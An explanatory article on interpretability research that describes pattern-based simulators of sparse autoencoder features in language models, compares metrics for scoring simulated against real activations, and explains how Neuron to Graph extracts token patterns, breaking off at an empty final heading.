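# Simple pattern-based simulators of sparse autoencoder features and how they are scored

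## What is a simulator of a feature, and why write one as a simple pattern?

A language model such as GPT-2 turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers who study the model want to know what those numbers respond to. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that splits the lists into thousands or even millions of *features*. Each feature responds at some places in a text and stays at zero everywhere else. A *simulator* of a feature takes a description of when the feature responds and predicts where it will respond in a given text. The simulator can be a large language model or a fixed rule for matching tokens or characters, like a search pattern in a text editor. A simulator that uses a fixed rule is called a *pattern-based simulator*, and it needs no language model to run.

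### Tokens, activations and sparse autoencoders

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, cuts "don't" into "don" and "'t". The model then computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, and each layer adds its result to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

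Layers also contain *neurons*, single units that each produce one number per token. Neurons look like the natural thing to interpret, but many of them respond to a jumble of inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is that the model represents more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

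$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's vector at one token. The encoder (the left-hand equation) turns $x$ into a code $z$ with one entry per feature, and the decoder (the right-hand equation) rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $z$. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of $z$ is negative. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises large values in $z$, which leaves most entries at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues' own autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

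A feature's *activation* at a token is its entry in $z$. A feature *fires* when its activation exceeds some threshold, often zero. Firing is rare. The research group EleutherAI worked with an autoencoder of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, in which about 50 features are active at any one time, so the average feature fires on roughly one token in 2,600.

For example, a feature might fire on "stop" when the word ends a phrase like "don't stop" or "can't stop". Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that behaves this way. The upper row of numbers below shows illustrative activations for such a feature on a short sentence.

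| Token | Please | don | 't | stop | at | the | next | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "fires on *stop*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lower row shows the output of a simulator given a careless explanation. The simulator correctly predicts the real firing but adds a false one at the end.

### Explain, simulate, score

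The idea of judging an explanation by the predictions it yields comes, for language models, from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, lay out the procedure:

1. **Explain.** Run the model over 50,000 text excerpts, pick those on which the neuron responds most strongly, and show them to GPT-4 with the activations. GPT-4 writes a short explanation in English.
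2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the explanation and a text, but not the true activations. It predicts an activation for every token.
3. **Score.** Compare the predictions with the true activations, usually by their correlation.

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

The simulator, step 2 of the scheme, doesn't have to be a language model. Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and ignores everything else. That table is already a crude pattern-based simulator. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) went further in *Neuron to Graph*, building a program that extracts short token patterns from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Gao and colleagues later adapted it to sparse autoencoder features.

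A pattern can predict how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. Neuron to Graph, for example, stores a typical activation with each pattern. Predicting whether the feature fires probably matters more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that features are so sparse that predicting zero when a feature is silent and its mean non-zero activation when it fires could capture most of its variance.

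### From token lists to regular expressions

The weakest pattern language is a **token list**, such as "stop, Stop, stopping", which predicts that the feature fires wherever a listed token occurs. This is enough for some features. When EleutherAI placed the token that most activates a feature among 19 random ones, a substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers still fired. But a token list ignores context, so it cannot distinguish the two "stop"s in the table.

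An **n-gram** is a fixed sequence of n tokens, and the feature is predicted to fire on the last one. The two-token sequence "'t stop" predicts the whole table correctly, but it misses "don't ever stop", and every such variant needs its own entry. An **n-gram with wildcards** allows some positions to hold any token, so "'t * stop" covers both "don't ever stop" and "can't just stop". Neuron to Graph produces patterns in this form. Each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so when the distance between two tokens varies, each distance needs a separate pattern. Foote and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to the phrase "category: reptiles" and also depends on an earlier "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae. The "idae" can appear at almost any distance before the phrase.

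A **skip-gram rule** removes that restriction. It predicts a firing on one token if another given token occurred anywhere earlier. Skip-grams suit transformers because attention lets the current token draw on any previous one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with only a single attention layer therefore amounts to a table of word pairs plus a collection of skip-grams. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that fires on "then" when "If" came earlier.

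Skip-grams can match words that are far apart because they don't require the words to be adjacent. This also means that the rule "'t … stop" fires on "I can't see the bus stop", a mistake that the n-gram avoids. So skip-grams are not strictly more expressive than n-grams, and describing the reptile neuron requires elements of both. Skip-gram rules also can't express exceptions or comparisons of counts. Friedman and colleagues found features of both kinds in GPT-2 small. Some are suppressed by a particular earlier word, and a few depend on whether one word has occurred more often than another.

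A **regular expression**, or regex, can express everything above except the comparison of counts. The regex `n't (\w+ ){0,2}stop` matches "n't" and "stop" with at most two words between them, so it matches "don't you dare stop" but not "can't see the bus stop". Because a regex operates on characters, it can also describe parts of words: `\d` stands for any digit, and `idae` matches the ending whatever precedes it. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes the classical result that every regex is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that reads one character at a time and has only a fixed number of states as its memory. Such a machine can check whether the number of a's so far is odd, but not whether it equals the number of b's, because the count may exceed any fixed number of states. For the same reason, it cannot check whether brackets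 nested to any depth all close, which requires adding a stack.

Repetition causes a similar problem. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence, such as "ab…ab". Many regex tools can express this with backreferences, which match the same text that an earlier part of the pattern matched. Koo and colleagues point out that backreferences go beyond regular expressions in the mathematical sense and can take exponential time to run. Because a model's context has a limited length, a regex without backreferences could in principle capture any of these conditions, but it would be enormous. With vocabularies of over 100,000 tokens, a regex that lists every possible repeated pair is too long to serve as an explanation.

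No language on the ladder can refer to the meaning of text. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pattern for colour words in a political context, which should match "Green Party" but not "green apple". A regex can list the colours, but listing the political contexts is impractical.

### Running a regex against a model

A regex matches a run of characters, while a feature's activations belong to tokens, and the boundaries often don't line up. Koo and colleagues use the pattern `(foo)+d`, which matches one or more copies of "foo" followed by "d". If the vocabulary contains the token "food", that token covers both the last "foo" and the "d". The same string may also have several valid tokenizations. To solve this, they build a machine that converts tokens into characters and combine it with the regex's automaton, which produces an automaton that accepts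 tokens. They did this to force models to write valid code or data, but the combined automaton could also scan existing text. A cruder convention is to mark the token that contains the last character of the match.

A less obvious problem is that a regex run over a finished text can use later characters, while in GPT-type models the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. For example, a pattern for the whole word "cat" checks the next character to make sure that the word has ended. If a tokenizer splits "caterpillar" into "cat" and "erpillar", the pattern does not match at "cat" because of letters that cannot have influenced the feature's activation there. A fair test therefore runs the regex on the text up to each token in turn and checks whether a match ends at that token. Neuron to Graph avoids both problems because its patterns consist of tokens and its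 matching starts at the current token and works backwards.

### Why settle for so little

The main reason to write a simulator as a simple pattern is that it takes little compute to run, so it can be tested on enough text to expose its errors. This matters because features fire rarely. Suppose a simulator wrongly fires on one token in a thousand. A test on a few hundred tokens would probably show no errors. But if the feature fires on only one token in 2,600, false alarms on ordinary text would outnumber true firings by more than two to one.

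Simulating features with a language model is expensive. EleutherAI reported in July 2024 that simulating one feature on five excerpts took about 24,000 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of output. At the prices of the time, a million features would have cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five excerpts are also far too few to reveal a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. False alarms were a problem in a later EleutherAI experiment, in which a language model with English explanations replaced the encoder of the Gemma autoencoder. The model correctly identified 90% of the inactive features, but across the whole autoencoder that rate means about 13,000 false alarms, compared with about 50 real firings.

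Gao and colleagues chose patterns for this reason. They wanted to measure *precision*, the share of predicted firings that are real, as well as *recall*, the share of real firings that the simulator predicts. The older scores depended heavily on recall, so an explanation predicting that the "don't stop" neuron fires on every "stop" had scored well. They called precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph. The original program had taken about 48 hours on one modest graphics card to build patterns for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model, or about nine seconds per neuron. Once a pattern is built, matching it against new text requires only a lookup.

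Patterns are also deterministic and add no outside knowledge, so every hit and miss comes from the pattern itself. A language model used as a simulator may make up for a poor explanation by guessing well. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets the simulators scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples, where always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5. Adding explanations changed little. This evidence applies only partly to features, because a simulator with no explanation cannot tell which feature to predict. But a language model given a vague explanation can still infer more than the explanation states.

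English is also imprecise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the GPT-4 explanations that Bills and colleagues had published and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The paper, which Atkinson and Feucht quote, suggests that an existing formalism such as a programming language may be a better medium for explanations.

Formal patterns are also easy to search and compare. Foote and colleagues found their repeated-sequence neuron by searching for every graph in which the same token appears both as context and as the token the neuron fires on, which requires only plain matching. They also compared the token sets of all neurons and identified 60 pairs with nearly the same behaviour. When a pattern fires in the wrong place, a reader can see which part matched and fix that part.

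Writing a simulator as a simple pattern limits what it can express. Gao and colleagues concede that Neuron to Graph "is only able to capture very simple patterns". A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the feature may follow no clear rule, or it may follow one that a short list of n-grams cannot express, such as a rule that depends on meaning, counts or repetition.

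## How are simulated activations scored against real ones?

A simulator and the autoencoder each assign one number to every token of a text, so scoring the simulator means comparing two lists of numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of doing this. The choice matters a great deal for features that fire rarely. Two common scores can rank the same two rules in opposite orders, and changing the test texts can reverse the ranking under a single score.

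In an invented example, a feature fires on 100 tokens in a text of 1,000,000, each of them a "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't". Rule A predicts a firing on every "stop". It matches 500 tokens, and the feature fires on 95 of them. The other five firings are on "STOP" in capitals, which the rule doesn't match. Rule B predicts a firing only on the "stop" of "don't stop". It matches 40 tokens, and the feature fires on 39 of them. Rule A is too broad and rule B is too narrow. EleutherAI uses the same kind of feature to illustrate these two ways an explanation can fail.

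| | Hits (TP) | False alarms (FP) | Misses (FN) | Correct silences (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: "stop" | 95 | 405 | 5 | 999,495 |
| Rule B: "don't stop" | 39 | 1 | 61 | 999,899 |

### Scores that ask only whether the feature fires

Precision and recall follow directly from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Rule A has a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.95. Rule B has a precision of 0.975 and a recall of 0.39. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some studies treat the neuron as a detector of the concept rather than the concept as a predictor of the neuron, which swaps precision and recall. It therefore helps to check which convention a paper uses.

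Neither number is enough alone. A rule that matches every token has perfect recall, and a rule that matches a single safe token has perfect precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Rule A gets an F1 of 0.32 and rule B gets 0.56. Some papers instead report intersection over union, $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, which always ranks rules in the same order as F1.

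Plain accuracy, the share of tokens on which the rule is right, is nearly useless here. A rule that never fires is right on 99.99% of tokens, which beats rule A. *Balanced accuracy* tries to repair this by averaging the accuracy on firing tokens and the accuracy on silent ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

Under balanced accuracy, a rule that never fires gets 0.5. But rule A gets 0.975 and rule B only 0.695, which reverses the order that F1 gave on the same text and predictions. Rule A is wrong four times out of five when it predicts a firing, but its 405 false alarms are a tiny share of the 999,900 silent tokens and lower its score by only 0.0002. Rule B's 61 misses are a large share of the 100 firings and lower its score by 0.305.

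### Scores that use strength

Some simulators output a graded prediction for each token. Two scores use the grades while still treating the real activation as a yes or no. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) is the probability that a random firing token gets a higher prediction than a random silent one, with ties counting half. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) comes from lowering the cut-off on the predictions step by step. With $P_i$ and $R_i$ for the precision and recall at step $i$, it is

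$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i.$$

A plain pattern either matches or doesn't, so its predictions have only two values and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. For a rare feature, its AUPRC is almost exactly precision times recall, which is 0.18 for rule A and 0.38 for rule B.

The Pearson correlation uses strength on both sides. With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, it is

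$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

Correlation has been the default score. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that correlate simulated with real activations and only one, by Gao and colleagues, that reports F1. If the activations in the example are all 0 or 1, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall: 0.42 for rule A and 0.62 for rule B. Multiplying all predictions by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so a simulator can get a perfect score even if its predictions are on the wrong scale.

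*Explained variance* does depend on the scale. It compares the squared errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average activation everywhere:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t (a_t - s_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}.$$

If rule A predicts 1 at each match, its squared errors sum to 410, while the baseline's sum to about 100. The rule therefore does far worse than predicting the average, with an explained variance of −3.1. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues, who substituted simulated values into the model itself, first multiplied them by the factor that minimises the squared error, $E[sa]/E[s^2]$, where $E$ is the average over tokens. In the example, this factor equals the rule's precision, so rule A should predict 0.19 at each match instead of 1, which raises its explained variance to 0.18. Rule B's stays at about 0.38.

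Real firings also differ in strength, which limits how much any yes/no rule can explain. Suppose a rule finds every firing without error and predicts the mean strength each time. For a rare feature, it explains about $1/(1+\kappa^2)$ of the variance, where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the strengths divided by their mean. That is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 50% if the two are equal. Paulo and colleagues' argument that yes/no predictions could capture most of a feature's variance therefore holds when the strengths don't vary too widely.

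*Kendall's tau-b* ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It takes every pair of tokens and checks whether the token with the higher prediction also has the higher activation:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_a)(C+D+T_s)}}.$$

In tau-b, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $D$ the number in opposite order, $T_a$ the number tied only in the real activations, and $T_s$ the number tied only in the simulated ones. The correction for ties is needed because nearly all activations are zero. On yes/no lists, tau-b equals the Pearson correlation, so it adds information only when predictions are graded. It can also compare two rankings of features, such as one by F1 and one by correlation.

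The next table gives the scores of both rules on the full text and on a test set of 100 tokens where the feature fires and 100 random tokens where it does not.

| Score | Needs strength? | A, full text | B, full text | A, 100 + 100 | B, 100 + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | no | 0.19 | 0.975 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | no | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| F1 | no | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
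| Balanced accuracy | no | 0.975 | 0.695 | 0.975 | 0.695 |
| AUROC | of predictions | 0.975 | 0.695 | 0.975 | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | of predictions | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.975 | 0.695 |
| Pearson correlation | of both | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Kendall's tau-b | order only | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Explained variance, rescaled | of both | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.90 | −0.22 |

### Where to put the firing threshold

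Every yes/no score depends on what counts as firing. Zero is the natural threshold for a sparse autoencoder, but it counts the faintest activation the same as the strongest. Many pipelines use a higher threshold. When Gao and colleagues shortened a text to find the part that matters to a feature, they counted the feature as still active only if its activation kept at least half of its original strength.

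Raising the threshold can change a score substantially. Suppose the 39 firings that rule B finds are strong and the other 61 are weak. At a threshold of half the maximum, only the 39 strong ones count. Rule B's F1 rises from 0.56 to 0.99 and rule A's falls from 0.32 to 0.14, although the rules, the text and the model are unchanged. Both thresholds are valid, but the higher one measures performance on strong firings only, and it lowers the feature's base rate from 100 to 39 per million tokens.

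Other studies count only the top few percent of activations as firing. This works better for neurons than for rare features. In the example text, a cut-off at the top 0.2% would include 2,000 tokens, and at least 1,900 of them would have an activation of zero. Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one cut-off that works for all neurons. They suggest this is one reason why scores that keep the full activations did somewhat better in their tests.

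### Why the order reverses on a small test set

On the 100 + 100 set, rule A's F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.97, while rule B's stays at 0.56. Test sets like this are common. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested each feature against ten random negative sentences, even though it argues that such pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores.

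The cause is a short piece of arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of tokens on which the feature fires), $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of silent tokens that the rule matches). A fraction $\pi r$ of all tokens are hits, and a fraction $(1-\pi)f$ are false alarms. Precision is the hits divided by all matches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

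For rule A, $r$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 405/999,900, or about 0.0004. The formula gives 0.19 on the full text, where $\pi$ is 0.0001, and 0.9996 on the small set, where $\pi$ is 0.5. A sample of 100 random silent tokens contains 0.04 false alarms on average, so most such test sets contain none.

It helps to write the same formula as odds, meaning hits per false alarm:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

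Moving from the full text to the small set multiplies every rule's odds by 9,999. Both rules then have a precision close to 1, so only recall separates them, and rule A has higher recall. Balanced accuracy doesn't contain $\pi$, so it is the same on both sets. This is convenient for comparing studies, but it means that balanced accuracy ranks rule A first whatever the value of $\pi$.

The two F1 scores are equal at about 3,570 silent tokens per firing. The natural ratio is 9,999, so making firings three times as common as they naturally are is enough to rank the wrong rule first. With 100 firings, a test set would need more than 350,000 silent tokens for the correct rule to rank first.

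Standard benchmarks fall far short of this. SAEBench, a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, has a language model judge 14 windows of text per feature. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), four windows contain a firing and ten are random, each window is 21 tokens long, and the score is plain accuracy. A rule that never fires would score 0.71. Rule A would average about 0.98 and rule B about 0.83.

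### Why simulation scoring leans towards recall

Bills and colleagues' score is a correlation over whole excerpts, so it doesn't mix firing and silent tokens in equal parts, but their choice of excerpts has much the same effect as balancing the two. Neurons fire so rarely that a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing. Atkinson and Feucht explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most strongly, which researchers call *top-and-random* sampling.

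In a sample of ten 64-token excerpts, five with one firing of the example feature and five random, the feature fires on one token in 128 instead of one in 10,000. Rule A raises a false alarm only if "stop" appears without "don't", "can't" or "won't", and the chance of this in the five random excerpts is about 12%. With average numbers of hits and false alarms, rule A's correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.42 on the full text. Rule B's stays at 0.62. If the strongest firings all follow "don't", selecting the top excerpts raises rule B's correlation close to 1 as well, so the scores don't distinguish the two rules.

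Gao and colleagues criticised this dependence on recall when they turned to patterns. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI also considers simulation scoring biased towards recall. Gao and colleagues add that the problem grows with larger autoencoders, whose features are sparser and more specific.

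*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports a precision of 0.64 even for explanations of the 0.6% of neurons that counted as well explained under GPT-4's scores. More than a third of the predicted activations therefore did not occur. OpenAI limits its own claim to the top excerpts, describing a score of 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

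Top-and-random sampling has a second weakness. Since some excerpts contain strong activations and others contain almost none, a simulator can gain a good deal just by telling the excerpts apart. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into two parts:

$$\rho = \rho_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2} + \rho_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta.$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation within excerpts, $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages, and $\eta^2$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts ($\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations). A simulator that predicts a constant value for each excerpt can therefore reach a score of $\eta$ without identifying where in an excerpt the feature fires.

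Chen tested this on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, whose files list the top-activating excerpts first. A rule that uses no explanations and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none afterwards averaged a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's published simulations, which did use the explanations, averaged 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 is somewhat optimistic, but correlations from this benchmark should clearly be reported alongside such a baseline.

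### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues test whether a score can detect a rule that is too broad or too narrow. They start with a neuron and a concept that describes it well, with a label on every input that contains the concept. The *missing labels test* removes a random half of the labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* doubles the original number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1 and require a drop of at least 0.001 in over 90% of cases. The cases include real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

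Five scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union. For some of the scores, the next table shows the share of real neurons on which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
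| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | fails |
| Spearman rank correlation | 64% | 49% | fails |

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. For a neuron that matches its concept perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels lowers F1 by a third at any base rate $\pi$. It lowers balanced accuracy by $\pi/(2(1-\pi))$, which is 0.06 for a neuron that is active on a tenth of inputs but only 0.00005 for the "stop" feature. A score can therefore work well on common concepts but fail to penalize overly broad explanations of rare ones. Pearson correlation passes on uniformly sampled inputs but fails on a top-and-random sample, so the sampling causes that failure.

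Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks, may have failed partly because of how ties were handled. If tied values share an average rank, the two correlations should be equal on yes/no lists. They differ in the tests with simulated yes/no neurons, so the ranking probably broke ties arbitrarily. Kendall's tau-b corrects for ties, but it was not among the 18 scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct explanation they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation reached 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. This ranking is weaker evidence than the two sanity checks because output neurons may differ from the hidden units that researchers usually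 want to explain. Passing the checks is also only a minimum requirement. F1 passes them but still put the "stop" rules in the wrong order on the 100 + 100 set.

### Choosing the negatives

The most direct remedy is to run the rule over ordinary, continuous text, which keeps the natural base rate. This is practical for pattern-based simulators because the language model has to process the text only once, and the stored activations can be reused for every feature and rule. A million tokens contain 100 firings of the example feature, enough to estimate rule A's recall with a standard error of 0.02.

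When each prediction is expensive, researchers can oversample inputs that activate the feature and correct for it afterwards. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a proper correction removes the bias of top-and-random sampling. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) used this kind of importance sampling with paid human raters, who judged 180 inputs per neuron. The expected error in the estimated correlations was 20 to 25%.

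One could estimate precision by measuring $r$ and $f$ on a small sample and inserting the natural $\pi$ into the formula above, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of $f$. If a rule raises no false alarms on 100 random silent tokens, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At a base rate of 0.0001 and a recall of 0.95, precision would then be 0.003. The sample is therefore compatible with almost any precision, and no correction can remove that uncertainty.

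Another approach is to pick negatives that are hard to tell from firings. Paulo and colleagues explain that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context, because the token is unlikely to appear among them. EleutherAI suggested taking negatives from texts where a similar feature fires, measuring similarity between the two features' decoder directions.

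*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the choice of silent examples can change the scores of the same explanations. Language models read an explanation and a text excerpt, then judged whether the feature fires at the excerpt's last token. Each feature had up to 50 firing examples, 50 random silent ones and 50 silent ones on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. For 100 random features of a standard autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the mean AUROC was 0.83 with the random silent examples and 0.71 with the harder ones. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

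Near-miss negatives also need care. If the test set consists of 100 firing tokens and 100 silent "stop"s, rule A raises a false alarm on every negative, yet its F1 is 0.64, compared with 0.56 for rule B. This happens because a rule that fires on everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the tokens are firings. Correlation ranks the rules correctly, with −0.16 for rule A and 0.49 for rule B. Including all 405 silent "stop"s instead of 100 also restores the correct order under F1. Near misses also reveal only the errors that their author thought of. A rule that fires on any word after "n't" would look almost perfect on this set, because the set contains none of its many false alarms, such as "don't know".

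A third remedy is to sample the rule's own matches and check how many are real firings, which avoids having to guess where the rule goes wrong. About 19 of 100 random matches of rule A would be firings, giving an estimate of its precision at the natural base rate with a standard error of 0.04. Recall comes from a separate random sample of firings, and the two together give F1. This method suits patterns because a plain text search finds their matches. No such search exists for an English explanation, so, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured precision on text generated to fit the explanation. That precision applies to the generated text, which may differ from what the model normally reads.

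Gao and colleagues measured the recall of each feature's patterns on up to 16 firings that they had not used to build the patterns. If the true recall is 0.39, 16 firings give a standard error of 0.12. That is small enough for an average over many features but too large to judge a single feature.

None of these remedies helps if the way the excerpts are cut reveals where the feature activates most strongly. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations, stores many examples as windows of 17 tokens centred on the strongest activation. On 500 random GPT-2 small features, Chen found that predicting 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere gives a mean correlation of 0.73 without using any explanation. On windows that Chen cut from ordinary text at random positions, the best fixed position scored 0.015. One commercial model averaged 0.33 on those windows with the right explanations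 and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same excerpts.

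## How can a pattern be extracted automatically from examples?

Neuron to Graph, or N2G, finds token patterns by editing texts that strongly activate a neuron. It runs the model on each edited version and keeps the tokens that affect the neuron's activation. Foote and colleagues tested it on ordinary neurons, before sparse autoencoders were common, but it needs only one activation value per token, so it also works for sparse autoencoder features. Researchers still study neurons too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 neurons to account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and this description was as compact as the one sparse autoencoder features gave.

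### Cutting a text down to the tokens that matter

N2G starts from Neuroscope, a website that lists the 20 texts from a model's training data that activate each neuron most strongly. In each text, the program finds the token with the highest activation, which Foote and colleagues call the pivot. It discards everything after the pivot, because later tokens cannot affect the pivot's activation. It also removes the preceding tokens, then puts them back one at a time, moving left from the pivot, and reruns the model after each addition. It stops when the activation on the pivot reaches half of its value in the full text.

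Suppose an invented neuron responds to "stop" after a negative contraction, and its highest activation anywhere is 10. One of its top texts contains "You can't just stop", with an activation of 8 on "stop". Pruning might go as follows:

| Text given to the model | Activation on "stop" |
|---|---|
| stop | 1 |
| just stop | 1.5 |
| 't just stop | 6 |

The third version passes the halfway mark of 4, so the program keeps "'t just stop" and drops the rest.

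Some of the remaining tokens may be there only because they stood between the pivot and something important. To find out, N2G replaces each context token in turn with a padding token, which carries no content, and measures the activation on the pivot again. The importance of a token is the share of the activation that disappears:

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{perturbed}}}{a_{\text{original}}}.$$

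Here $a_{\text{original}}$ is the pivot's activation in the pruned text and $a_{\text{perturbed}}$ is its activation after the replacement. If padding out "'t" lowers the activation from 6 to 1.2, the importance of "'t" is 0.8. If padding out "just" lowers it only to 5.4, the importance of "just" is 0.1.

The formula printed in the main paper has the ratio upside down. It would give "'t" an importance of −4, even though, according to the accompanying text, a large drop in activation marks a token as necessary. An earlier workshop paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), prints the formula in the form above and classes a token as important if its importance is above 0.75. In the example, "'t" is above this cut-off, while "just" is not and becomes a wildcard.

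Ten or twenty texts contain only a few of the phrases that can activate a neuron. N2G therefore generates variants using DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks based on the words on both sides. The program blanks out each important context token, inserts DistilBERT's most likely substitutes and runs the original model on the resulting texts. It keeps a variant if the pivot's activation is more than half of what it was in the pruned text.

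Suppose a second top text has been pruned to "'t stop", with an activation of 7. DistilBERT might predict "never" and "to" in place of "'t". If "never stop" gives 4.5 and "to stop" gives 1, only "never stop" is kept. This shows that the neuron responds to more than contractions, which the two texts alone would not have shown. The workshop version did not check the activation and accepted any substitute to which its language model gave a high enough probability.

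### A trie read backwards

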